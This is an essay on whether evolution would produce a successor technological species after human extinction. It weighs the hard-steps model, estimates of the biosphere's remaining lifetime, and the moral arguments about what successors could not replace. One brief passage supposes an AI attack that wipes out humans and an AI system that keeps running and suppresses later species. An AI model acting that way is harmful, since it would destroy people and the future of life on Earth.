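One hopeful argument starts from how long our own evolution took. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about 8 million years ago, and the first mammals about 200 million years ago. The Earth should stay habitable for at least several hundred million more years, so there seems to be plenty of time for another technological species to evolve. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill replies that this argument is too hasty, because we don't know how unlikely the evolutionary transitions that led to humans were.

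Chimpanzees have had the same 8 million years as humans since the two lineages split, but their tools are still simple, such as stones for cracking nuts. The human timeline shows how long one species took to develop advanced technology, but not how often species do so. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) uses dice to explain the difference. Two sixes in a row are almost certain to turn up in 200 throws, but have only about a 24 per cent chance of turning up in twelve. If observers could exist only when the sixes came up within twelve throws, every observer would see a quick success, even though most games fail.

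### How much time is left

The Sun will be about 9 per cent brighter in a billion years. The effect on life depends largely on carbon dioxide, which rainwater removes from the air and which then reacts slowly with rock. This process, called weathering, speeds up as the climate warms. If weathering responds strongly to heat, it will keep the planet cool but remove so much carbon dioxide that plants starve. If it responds weakly, plants will have enough carbon dioxide but will eventually overheat.

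Estimates of how much longer plants can survive have grown a great deal. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated 100 million years. Ten years later, Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the estimate to 900 million, because maize and many grasses can live on much less carbon dioxide than most plants. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used newer data on weathering and got 1.6 to 1.86 billion years.

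Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, then looked for what might bring the date forward. Strong weathering on the sea floor could bring it forward by about 300 million years. Swings in volcanic carbon dioxide emissions are more worrying. If they are as large as in some reconstructions of the past billion years, Zhu and colleagues can say only that the chance of plants dying out within a billion years is below 50 per cent.

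Haqq-Misra and Wolf give the newest estimate in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026). They used a three-dimensional climate model and found that simpler models had exaggerated the warming from a brighter Sun. With strong weathering, carbon dioxide falls too low for most plants within about 500 million years, by the conventional limit. Maize and similar grasses need less of it and last for 1.35 billion years, and a few hardier plants might last for 1.84 billion. With weak weathering, the land becomes too hot for most plants after 1.68 billion years and for all of them after 1.87 billion.

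But a technological species needs more than living plants. The limits for overheating are average surface temperatures of 50°C and 65°C, which no large mammal could endure. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, expect oxygen to decline in the distant future. They put the minimum for long-term human settlement at 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the minimum for an open fire at about 88 per cent, so smelting metal may become impossible long before grass dies out.

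Older, more cautious estimates therefore still matter. Ord told Big Think that complex life probably has about 500 million years left, and Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, use 600 million. A billion years is a reasonable middle figure for the calculations below.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 Carter suggested that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star allows. Humans took over 4 billion years to appear, which is roughly as long as the Sun can keep a planet like ours habitable, even though the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star depend on quite different processes. If intelligent life usually took much less time than that, we should have appeared early. If it usually took about the same time, the match would be a remarkable coincidence. If it usually takes far longer,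 most habitable planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do tend to produce it late.

He suggested that the delay comes from a few hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions with an expected waiting time longer than the planet stays habitable. Suppose n such steps have to happen in order within a window of L years. Once the previous step is complete, step i has a small, constant yearly chance λᵢ of happening. The chance that all n steps are complete by time t is then about

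λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ/n!

On most planets the window closes first. Now take only the lucky planets that finish in time. To find the share of them that had already finished by an earlier time t, we divide the expression at t by its value at L. The λs cancel, and what remains is

(t/L)ⁿ

The timing therefore doesn't depend on how unlikely the hard steps are. On the lucky planets, the steps fall like n points dropped at random onto a line of length L. They divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the last gap is the time that remains. On average, the last step therefore happens at nL/(n + 1), which leaves L/(n + 1). One hard step leaves half the window on average, and four leave a fifth.

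We can also use the formula backwards. With about 4.5 billion years behind us and R billion ahead, the best-fitting number of hard steps is 4.5/R:

| Habitable time left | Best-fitting number of hard steps |
|---|---|
| 5 billion years | 0.9 |
| 1.8 billion years | 2.5 |
| 1 billion years | 4.5 |
| 500 million years | 9 |

Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years and concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. By 2007 the estimate was closer to 1 billion years, and he raised the number of steps to five, or six if life began on Mars. The model's fit to Earth's history is very loose, because the steps can fall at any time in the habitable period.

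If humans died out, surviving rats and crows would already have complex cells, sexual reproduction and brains. Evolution would have to repeat only the last of these steps, from a fairly clever animal to one that builds a technological civilisation.

Carter's timing argument gives little evidence about whether that particular step is hard. Suppose the last hard step was the origin of animals, about 600 million years ago, and everything since was easy. That step came 3.9 billion years after Earth formed and left 1.6 billion years before Earth becomes uninhabitable, which fits two or three hard steps. The dates fit a hard step at the end about as well, but the prospects for a restart would be very different.

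### How rare do the dates make us?

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates how long four evolutionary steps would usually take from when they happened on Earth, rather than assuming that certain steps were hard. The steps are the origin of life, complex cells, sex and human intelligence. The main calculation assumes that the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. It dates life to 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sex to 1.2 billion and intelligence to roughly the present.

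They also needed a starting assumption, or prior, about how long each step might take. They gave each order of magnitude equal probability, so an average wait of 1 to 10 billion years was initially as likely as one of 10 to 100 billion. The shortest wait they allowed was about as long as a bacterium takes to divide, and the longest was 10¹⁹ years. They then corrected for the fact that nobody could study these dates unless every step had happened in time.

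After the correction, the dates still rule out steps that are very quick on average, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. But they do not rule out extremely slow steps, since anyone who looks back at a slow step will find that it happened in time. With two steps in the model, over 90 per cent of the probability falls on rates that give intelligent life less than a 1 per cent chance of evolving before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. With three or four steps, over 99 per cent does.

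Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and we may be alone in the observable universe. Finding that complex cells appeared 3 billion years ago would not change this conclusion much. Finding that any step toward intelligent life had a second, independent origin would matter more, because something that happened twice on one planet can't be astronomically unlikely. Multicellular life, for instance, arose more than 40 times.

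Their result depends a lot on the longest wait they allow, and the dates do not help to choose it. This is easiest to see if we apply the same method to the last step alone. Suppose a technological species could have evolved at any time since animals appeared 600 million years ago, and the window closes in a billion years. The chance of another one evolving in that billion years would be:

| Longest average wait considered possible | Chance of a successor |
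|---|---|
| 100 billion years | 34% |
| 10 trillion years | 20% |
| 10¹⁹ years | 9% |

The fossil record is the same in all three rows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that low limits are unreasonable because some transitions may need a rare combination of many changes. The wait for language, for example, could be very long if it required several mutations that were useless until they came together, but fairly short if each small improvement in communication helped its speakers survive, as Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom have argued. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also treats symbolic language as a possible bottleneck.

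A deeper dispute concerns what our own existence proves. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises an objection to Carter by Daniel Whitmire, who was writing about the origin of life. Carter treats the existence of life on Earth as certain whether life starts easily or not, so it is not evidence for either possibility. Whitmire thinks we should ask how probable it was beforehand. Suppose we apply this to intelligence, and start by thinking it equally likely that a planet like ours has a 90 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it. Our existence then makes the first hypothesis 900 times as likely as the second on Whitmire's approach, but leaves the odds even on Carter's.

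Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that a related principle, which favours hypotheses with more observers, would undermine their result. They set it aside because it would give great weight to almost any bizarre theory that posited enough copies of the Earth. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't settle how we should reason from our own existence, and any estimate of the chance of a restart depends heavily on how we do that.

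### Perhaps there were no hard steps

Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard. They examined eight published lists of candidate hard steps. All eight included the origin of life and the origin of humans, and six included the origin of complex cells. Biologists suspect these events were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give three other explanations for this apparent uniqueness.

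Sometimes an evolutionary innovation may look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. The ancestor of plants and many algae gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. Then they discovered that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably not know about them.

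In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may have kept later ones out by taking the available food and space, or by destroying the conditions it arose in. For example, life probably began without oxygen, but photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, so life could hardly begin in the same way today.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans arrived so late because the Earth previously had too little oxygen for them. The atmosphere had practically no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly modern levels only 420 to 400 million years ago. People could therefore have lived here permanently for only the last 9 per cent or so of the Earth's history. On this account, we appeared near the end of the habitable period because only that part of it suits us. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the older model, but they suggest testing it by looking for oxygen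 in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets, where it should be common if they are right.

This account gives two reasons for optimism that another technological species would evolve. The atmosphere already contains oxygen, so a later species would not have to wait for it to build up. And if humans have been preventing other species from adopting our way of life, our extinction would remove that obstacle. The Neanderthals may be an example, though anthropologists still debate whether our ancestors drove them to extinction.

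Animals had enough oxygen for some 400 million years before humans appeared, and as far as we know none of them built a civilisation. Competition from humans can't explain that. Mills and colleagues note that an industrial society from the distant past might have left little trace, but that is no evidence that one existed. The Neanderthals are also weak evidence that another technological species would evolve, because they inherited most of the necessary evolutionary steps from ancestors they shared with us. They show at most that the steps of the last few hundred thousand years were easy.

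Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a middle position. He keeps the hard steps but adds the long periods in which the planet had to change before the next step was possible. About half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the air. At least another billion passed between the first complex cells and the world of large animals. If these delays add up to Δ years, the time available for chance events is only L − Δ, and the average time left at the end becomes

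(L − Δ)/(n + 1)

If the window is 5.7 billion years long and humans appeared four-fifths of the way through, 1.14 billion years remain. The best fit is then four hard steps without delays, or 2.7 with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson uses the second figure to conclude that there were two or three. If we keep those delays but use the newer estimates and assume that 1.8 billion years remain, the best fit drops to 1.7, close to Carter's original one or two.

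Fewer hard steps would make life elsewhere more likely, but would not make another technological species more likely to evolve on Earth, because surviving animals have already completed the steps that Watson removes. He still counts the human step as unlikely, since he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

One possible reply, which Watson himself mentions as an alternative to hard steps, is that intelligence may depend on a great many innovations that each take time but lead fairly predictably to the next. Fish 400 million years ago might have been hundreds of easy steps away from building a radio, while crows and monkeys today might be only a few away. On this view, the long wait for humans is a poor guide to how long the next technological species would take to evolve.

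### From hard steps to odds

Both sides can cite studies of living animals. Mills and colleagues list tool use, problem-solving and social learning among the abilities that humans share with other species. Octopuses use tools too, although their last common ancestor with us was probably a small worm with little intelligence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose work Big Think describes, thinks that evolution often produces the same good solutions again, and that human-like intelligence is one of them.

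The biologist Ernst Mayr drew the opposite conclusion. He estimated that of about 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one developed intelligence like ours. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered that many different routes could lead to intelligence, so the overall chance might be high even if each route was very unlikely. Ord seems closer to Mayr. He told Big Think that re-evolution is some kind of safety net, but "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

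Suppose only the last step has to happen again. If its average wait is W and the Earth stays habitable for another R years, the chance that it happens in time is

p = 1 − e^(−R/W)

| Average wait (W) | p with 500 million years left | p with 1 billion | p with 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 billion years | 39% | 63% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 5% | 10% | 16% |
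| 100 billion years | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

If a billion years are left and the average wait for another technological species is 10 billion, the chance that one evolves is about 10 per cent. If the average wait is 100 million years, a successor is practically certain. Uncertainty about the average wait can change these figures a hundredfold, while the recent dispute over when plants will die out changes them by a factor of three or four at most.

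Someone who thinks the last step is equally likely to take 100 million years or 10 billion should put the overall chance, p, at about 55 per cent. If the harder possibility were a trillion years instead, p would still be about 50 per cent. So p is roughly the probability that the last step is easy, and present evidence doesn't justify putting that near zero or one.

The difficulty of evolving another technological species also affects the delay. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and the average wait is 100 million years, successors would probably appear with most of the habitable time remaining. If the average wait is 10 billion years, they will probably never appear. In the rare cases where they do, they could arrive at almost any point, after about 500 million years on average, which would leave them only half the habitable time. These estimates don't cover whether successors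 would do anything valuable with the time they had.

### It depends on what survives

Big Think uses the example of a flightless bird on Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, to show that evolution can repeat itself. The bird's ancestors had flown there from Madagascar. A flood wiped it out about 136,000 years ago, but after the sea fell, more of its relatives flew over from Madagascar, and their descendants also lost the ability to fly. This was possible only because a very similar bird had survived nearby.

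Our closest relatives might survive a disease that wiped out humans. Chimpanzees and gorillas already have grasping hands, large brains and complicated social lives, so a technological successor could in principle evolve from them within several million years. This is far from guaranteed, because their numbers are small and Turchin and Denkenberger warn that many dangerous pathogens, including flu, could infect other species too.

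Turchin and Denkenberger, who want to leave an archive on the Moon for the next civilisation, think one is most likely to appear either in roughly 10,000 years, if some humans survive, or in roughly 100 million years, if it has to come from a completely different lineage of animals. They think a date in between is less likely, because the catastrophe would have to kill every human and spare the great apes. The figure of 100 million years is only an order of magnitude, and it estimates when a new civilisation would appear if one does, not how likely that is.

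A disease aimed at humans could kill all of us and leave other large animals alive, but a large asteroid would be much less selective. The one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, killed almost every land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms. Chimpanzees and gorillas would probably not survive a repeat, although rats might. Humans might outlast the apes, because we can store food, build shelters and live on every continent. An asteroid or a volcanic winter bad enough to kill all of us would therefore probably leave very few large animals alive.

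If a catastrophe also wiped out the smaller animals, evolution would have to repeat more than the last step. For illustration, suppose that complex cells, animals and technological intelligence are all hard steps with an average wait of 10 billion years each, and a billion years remain:

| Most complex survivors | Hard steps to repeat | Chance of a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals and birds | 1 | 10% |
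| Single-celled organisms with complex cells | 2 | 0.5% |
| Bacteria | 3 | 0.015% |

Even if these steps are easy, there might not be enough time for them. The earliest clear fossils of complex cells are more than 1.6 billion years old, and no technological species appeared until humans. Evolution might be faster the second time because the air already contains oxygen, but it would have to be much faster to produce another technological species within a billion years.

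An AI attack could resemble either kind of disaster. A pathogen designed for humans might leave other life almost untouched, while an attack that darkened the sky or poisoned the oceans could destroy most of it. These odds also hold only if nothing on Earth stops a later species from developing, and an AI system that was still running might stop one.

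## If evolution produced successors, what would still be lost?

Suppose that humans die out and, ten million years later, the descendants of crows build cities, cure diseases and write novels. There are as many of them as there would have been of us, and they enjoy their lives as much as we would have. Without pure time preference, the wait takes up only 1 per cent of a billion-year future, and after that there is as much wellbeing on Earth as if we had survived.

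The argument that little is lost starts from the claim that species membership has no moral weight in itself. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, links this claim to the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that a mouse's pain is as bad as a human's if it is equally intense and lasts as long. By the same reasoning, a good life is worth as much when lived by a crow's descendant as by one of ours. If the loss of the future is what makes extinction so much worse than billions of ordinary deaths, a later civilisation of equal worth would replace most of what was lost.

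Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a catastrophe, because other people will be alive. Someone who thinks evolved successors could replace humanity can ask why those who live after us have to be human.

One possible loss is continuity between generations. Human generations overlap, so parents can teach their children to talk and builders can leave half-finished cathedrals to their apprentices. If crows evolved to take our place after we died out, no human would be there to hand anything over to them. Whether that matters depends on what made human survival valuable.

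### A pathogen and an asteroid

If successors can replace us, two disasters that each kill every human may not be equally bad. Suppose, for illustration, that the next century brings a 1 per cent chance of an engineered pathogen that kills all humans but no other species, and a 0.01 per cent chance of an asteroid that kills all humans and every other land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Suppose also that the chance that no successors evolve is 70 per cent after the pathogen and 95 per cent after the asteroid.

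| Value of successors' future compared with ours | Share of value lost after the pathogen | Share lost after the asteroid | Expected loss from the pathogen, as a multiple of the asteroid's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Half | 85% | 97.5% | 87 |
| The same | 70% | 95% | 74 |

The possibility of successors makes the asteroid relatively more important, but the pathogen remains by far the bigger risk. Without discounting, the time successors take to evolve matters very little. If they took one million years to evolve after the pathogen and 100 million after the asteroid, the ratio in the last row would still be about 73. With a pure time preference of 0.1 per cent a year, successors would hardly count and the ratio in every row would return to 100.

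Even if there were a 50% chance that successors as good as us would evolve after a disease wiped us out, preventing the disease would keep half its importance. Someone dividing a budget between biosecurity and asteroid defence would therefore have to be very optimistic about evolution to change the split much.

### Would life on Earth do better without us?

Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, goes further and considers whether human extinction might be good for the rest of life. He takes the aim to be that life from Earth settles outside the solar system before the ageing Sun destroys the planet, which requires an intelligent species. Let s₁ be the chance that humans manage this, p the chance that another intelligent species evolves if we die out, and s₂ the chance that this species then succeeds. Human extinction favours life on Earth only if

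p × s₂ > s₁

If humans and their successors are equally likely to succeed, the inequality can't hold, because p is always below 1. For it to hold, the successors would have to be considerably more capable or more careful than us. Tonn finds this very hard to justify, since a new species could as easily be worse. He also thinks p is low, as he did in *Distant futures and the environment* (2002). That paper argues that we have a duty to keep life from Earth going even after the planet becomes uninhabitable.

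The inequality can hold on pessimistic assumptions about humans. If s₁ is 10 per cent, p is 50 per cent and s₂ is 40 per cent, life has a 20 per cent chance without us and only 10 per cent with us. But this leaves out the possibility that humans survive for now, fail later and still leave time for another species. If p′ is the chance that one evolves after a later human failure, the chance of success with humans is

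s₁ + (1 − s₁) × p′ × s₂

With p′ also at 50 per cent, this comes to 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without us. Human survival always gives the higher chance if a later failure would leave other species as good a chance as extinction now would. In this example, extinction now gives the higher chance only if p′ is below about 28 per cent. It could be that low if humans first destroyed most of the animals that could have succeeded them.

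Tonn's comparison therefore gives us a reason to protect other species, but hardly a reason to welcome our own extinction. It also measures only whether life escapes from the Earth and leaves out the people who would die.

### If successors might not come, or might be worse

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that human extinction would still be a grave risk even if we were 90 per cent confident that another technological species would evolve. A 10 per cent chance of no successors means an expected loss of 100 million years out of a billion. Without discounting, that is a million times the loss from a century's setback. This reason for counting extinction as a loss disappears only if successors are certain.

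Successors might also do less good with the time they have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, judge futures by the preferences we would hold after long, well-informed reflection. They think these preferences probably depend on human culture and brain structure, so our descendants are more likely than another species to act on them.

They apply this to two imaginary people. Chris expects a human future to be good on balance, and Ana expects it to be bad. If nothing followed human extinction, Ana should prefer extinction. But if a worse civilisation might take our place, she may have reason to want humans to survive.

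For illustration, measure good and bad in the same units and suppose a human future would contain 100 units in all. Chris expects 80 good and 20 bad, a net value of +60. Ana expects 40 good and 60 bad, a net value of −20. If there is an even chance of successors whose future also contains 100 units, the expected value after human extinction is:

| Successors' ratio of good to bad, compared with ours | Chris | Ana |
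|---|---|---|
| The same | +30 | −10 |
| Half | +17 | −25 |
| A quarter | 0 | −36 |

Chris prefers human survival in every row. Ana prefers extinction only in the first row. In the other two, she should want humans to survive even though she expects their future to be bad.

Ana changed her mind assuming that the successors would produce as much good and bad as we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow that an alien civilisation might care about things that seem neutral to us and produce little good or bad. If its future contained only a tenth as many units, Ana's middle figure would be −2.5, and she would prefer extinction again.

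If we assume that equally good successors are certain to evolve, we cannot object to extinction on the grounds that nobody might replace us or that our replacements might have worse values. Any remaining loss must be of something that those successors would not replace.

### The people who die

Even if crows built a civilisation in ten million years, the people who died would still have lost the rest of their lives. At 40 years each, eight billion people would lose 320 billion years of life. That is only four millionths of 1 per cent of the years that would be lived in a billion-year future with today's population. The loss therefore barely changes the total for an impersonal planner who doesn't discount, but on a strict person-affecting view it is practically the whole loss.

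In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it prevents millions of births, ends rational life and civilisation, causes pain and death, and causes psychological trauma. A contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint and civilisation is not a person. So the arrival of successors would not change how wrong extinction is.

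Humanity might also end without a disaster, if people stopped having children. Nobody would die early, though the last generation might be lonely and have too few nurses. Anyone who still thinks this would be a great loss must be counting something other than early deaths.

### Unfinished work

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) proposes that extinction would be bad partly because humanity would leave important projects incomplete. He separates the value of continuing an activity from the value of getting closer to its goal. He thinks art has no clear goal, so people can continue it but not complete it, whereas the goal of science is to understand nature systematically. He compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which early runners share in the result although they never see the finish.

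This value doesn't depend on how happy anyone is. Knutzen imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural progress and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. The longer future could contain more wellbeing but less meaning. He does not say how to weigh wellbeing against meaning.

It is unclear whether successors could finish our work. If it matters only that somebody eventually understands nature, crow physicists would be enough, and we would have lost only time. But Knutzen is concerned with projects already under way, and he speaks of future human beings carrying the baton forward. Crows who rediscovered gravity without knowing that we had existed would not be continuing our project. If they found an archive like the one Turchin and Denkenberger want to leave on the Moon, they could start where we stopped, so leaving good records might prevent part of this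 loss.

Repeating our discoveries might also be worth less than making them was. Mogensen discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's principle that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem has the most value, and that the value of repeating it falls towards zero. On that principle, successors who re-proved our theorems would add very little until they went beyond us. Even if they were as happy as we would have been, the Earth's history could contain less achievement than if we had survived.

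The value Knutzen describes has an upper limit because it comes from completing particular projects. It would also give no reason to avoid extinction if humanity had finished everything worth finishing. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, draws a much stronger conclusion from an "Unfinished Business Criterion" and two other obligations, calculating that the acceptable risk of extinction is 10⁻²⁰ or lower. Rodriguez estimates the natural risk at about one in a million each year, so no society could meet this standard.

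### Keeping humanity for its own sake

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. If curators could exchange a Fra Angelico for a slightly better painting, they would still have a reason to keep the Fra Angelico. Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is from valuing it for its special relation to us. He adds that we should accept some things as given. As a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, the bias is not absolute, so a sufficiently better replacement could still justify a loss.

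In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) applies a similar idea to our species. He contrasts wanting humanity to survive in order to maximise the number of happy lives with wanting it to survive because humanity is valuable for its own sake, and wanting it to continue is the right response to that value. The second reason explains why someone might care a lot about humanity lasting another million years but not about doubling the population. It also means that if another valuable species arrived later, it would not make up for losing ours, just as a new sphinx would not make up for demolishing the one at Giza.

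Finneron-Burns raises a difficulty for this argument in a later paper, ‘Humanity’. Frick explains the special value of humanity by its capacities, such as language, reason, art and a sensitivity to moral reasons. If "humanity" means these capacities rather than a species, humanity could continue without any humans, and intelligent crows might count as part of it. Finneron-Burns also imagines a virus that destroys people's ability to reason but leaves them alive, and suggests that *Homo sapiens* would then survive although humanity had ended.

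The gap in time makes this less convincing for a restart. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. If every tree died and a different kind of forest grew on the same hill ten million years later, most of us would call it a second forest. Someone who valued the first forest would have lost it, even though someone who values forests in general would have little to regret.

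A planner can include the loss of humanity's particular history in a calculation. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their outcomes can treat historical significance as valuable in itself. If that history is worth 5 per cent of the value of humanity's future, then 5 per cent would still be lost even if equally happy successors were certain to appear, plus whatever is lost during the wait. But nobody has a good way of choosing the percentage. Even its basis is in dispute, since Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, examines three explanations of why we should keep something we could replace with an equal or better thing, and finds problems with two of them.

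Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves this kind of protection. Cohen would not conserve an unjust institution merely because it had some good features, and humans are capable of great evil. Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy.

A consistent conservative should also mourn the species that humans destroy. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as animals did in the five great mass extinctions. Mogensen notes that today's tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Someone who loves the rainforests would not be comforted to hear that something equally splendid will eventually replace them. If that person is right, it is hard to see why the prospect of equally splendid successors should console us for the loss of humanity.

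Samuel Scheffler argues that people who know the end is coming would suffer much of the loss. He imagines that we live out our normal lives but everyone else dies soon afterwards. Many activities would then seem pointless, including research on a cancer that nobody would live long enough to cure. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that our own survival matters less to us, in one sense, than the survival of the human race.

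Knowing that successors would certainly evolve might console a geologist, but not a cancer researcher or someone trying to keep a language alive. So most of this loss would remain even if the successors were as good as us, provided that people saw extinction coming. If a pathogen killed everyone within a week, without warning, hardly anyone would have time to find their work pointless.

Handfield also thinks the strongest reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to eventually favour ending the species, so our descendants may have both a duty to end it and strong personal reasons not to.

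### Ten million years of wild animals

Wild animals would still live on Earth before any successors evolved. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Most small animals have far more offspring than can survive, and many of these starve or get eaten soon after birth. If their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, a restart would add ten million years of this suffering before anyone evolved who could reduce it.

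Nobody knows whether that is the right way to see wild animals' lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly modelled a future in which humans and animals like today's spread into space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each animal by its neuron count, and negative when they used the square root of that count, which gives insects much more weight. Other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

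Most of these animals would also live and die if humans survived, so the loss from human extinction is only the difference we make to them. So far we have mainly reduced their numbers by taking over their habitat. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, an online essay, estimates that this has reduced the number of insects alone by quadrillions. If humans died out, forests would grow back over farms and cities, and there would be more wild animals. This would increase suffering if their lives are bad on balance, and partly make up for our absence if their lives are good. If humans survived, they might also learn to help wild animals on a large scale, as they already do by vaccinating foxes against rabies.

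Discounting reduces the weight of the successors' civilisation far more than that of the extra animals' suffering, because the animals appear soon after we die out and the successors appear much later. At 0.1 per cent a year, ten million years of additional suffering count for as much as about 1,000 undiscounted years, while the successors' whole civilisation counts for practically nothing. A planner who discounts at this rate and thinks wild animals' lives are bad would therefore see practically nothing in a restart to offset the suffering, and would prefer the end of all complex life, at least once the dying was over.

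Some people draw that conclusion without discounting. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) considers whether we should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth. The answer would be easy if extinction were bad for every sentient being, but continued existence will bring enormous suffering, perhaps including that of our "post-human" descendants. Anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering will find it hard to say we should deflect the asteroid.

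Most people find their lives worth living, according to the surveys that Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, and on most moral views happiness can outweigh some suffering. Even people who give priority to reducing suffering disagree about extinction. The philosopher David Pearce, for example, argues that only humans or their descendants could end the cruelties of nature.

Mogensen points out that if humans die out, suffering on Earth has a limit, because the seas will boil away in one or two billion years. If humans survive, they could spread suffering to other planets and make it last much longer. Someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes than reaching the best ones might therefore see human survival as riskier than extinction. But successors able to settle other planets could also spread suffering, so a restart would only delay this danger and make it less likely.

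### Civilisations elsewhere

Successors need not come from Earth. *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a 2020 essay by MichaelA, points out that intelligent aliens might use the parts of the universe that our descendants would otherwise have settled. Our extinction would then be less bad than it seems if the aliens did something valuable there, and worse if they did harm.

For someone who adds up wellbeing, aliens reduce the loss from our extinction only if they would take our place. A happy civilisation in a distant galaxy adds the same amount of wellbeing whether we survive or not. If there were a 30 per cent chance that aliens would settle the region we would have settled, and their future would be half as valuable as ours, they would replace 15 per cent of what we lost, in expectation.

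On a view like Knutzen's, or one concerned with the highest achievements, a distant civilisation could matter even if it never came near us. If aliens already understand physics completely, that understanding exists in the universe even if we never reach it, though the human project would still be unfinished.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think we may be alone in the observable universe. If we are, extinction without successors on Earth would end all intelligent life in it. Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. During the ten million years before a successor appeared, nobody on Earth would be able to deflect an asteroid or relieve an animal's suffering.

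The two possible sources of successors, other species on Earth and aliens, are related because both depend partly on how easily intelligence evolves. If each had a 50 per cent chance of producing successors, the chance that neither did would be 25 per cent if they were independent and 50 per cent if both depended entirely on that one factor. But life itself may hardly ever begin, in which case aliens would be rare even if crows needed only a few more steps to become successors.

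The essay concludes that other civilisations should have little effect on how hard we try to prevent existential catastrophes, because we know too little about whether they exist and whether they would do good or harm. That is sensible while the probabilities are this vague, but finding an alien civilisation nearby would change the calculation a great deal.

### Would successors come to value the same things?

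How good we should expect successors to be depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Intelligent descendants of crows would discover the same prime numbers as we did, and on this view they might also discover that cruelty is wrong. Anti-realists think moral claims depend on the attitudes of those who make them. If humans care about fairness because of how our ancestors lived, a species with a different history could reach different moral views, however long it reflected.

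Suppose, for illustration, that a realist gives successors an 80 per cent chance of reaching roughly our considered values, and an anti-realist gives them 20 per cent. Suppose also that their future would be worth as much as ours if they reached those values, and a tenth as much if they didn't. The expected value of their future is then 82 per cent of ours for the realist and 28 per cent for the anti-realist. If there is an even chance that any successors evolve, the realist expects human extinction to destroy 59 per cent of the future's value, and the anti-realist expects it to destroy 86 per cent.

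But moral realism does not guarantee good successors. There may be moral truths that crows never find, or that they find and ignore. Humans kept slaves for thousands of years, and if there are moral truths, slavery was as wrong then as it is now. A realist should also admit that we could be mistaken, in which case successors with different values might do better than us.

Anti-realists can be optimistic for other reasons. Any species that builds a civilisation has to cooperate, and if it raises its young, it will probably care about them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that intelligent ants might coordinate better than humans. But the successors may cooperate with and care about only each other. Ants that cooperated perfectly within their colony could still be indifferent to every other animal.

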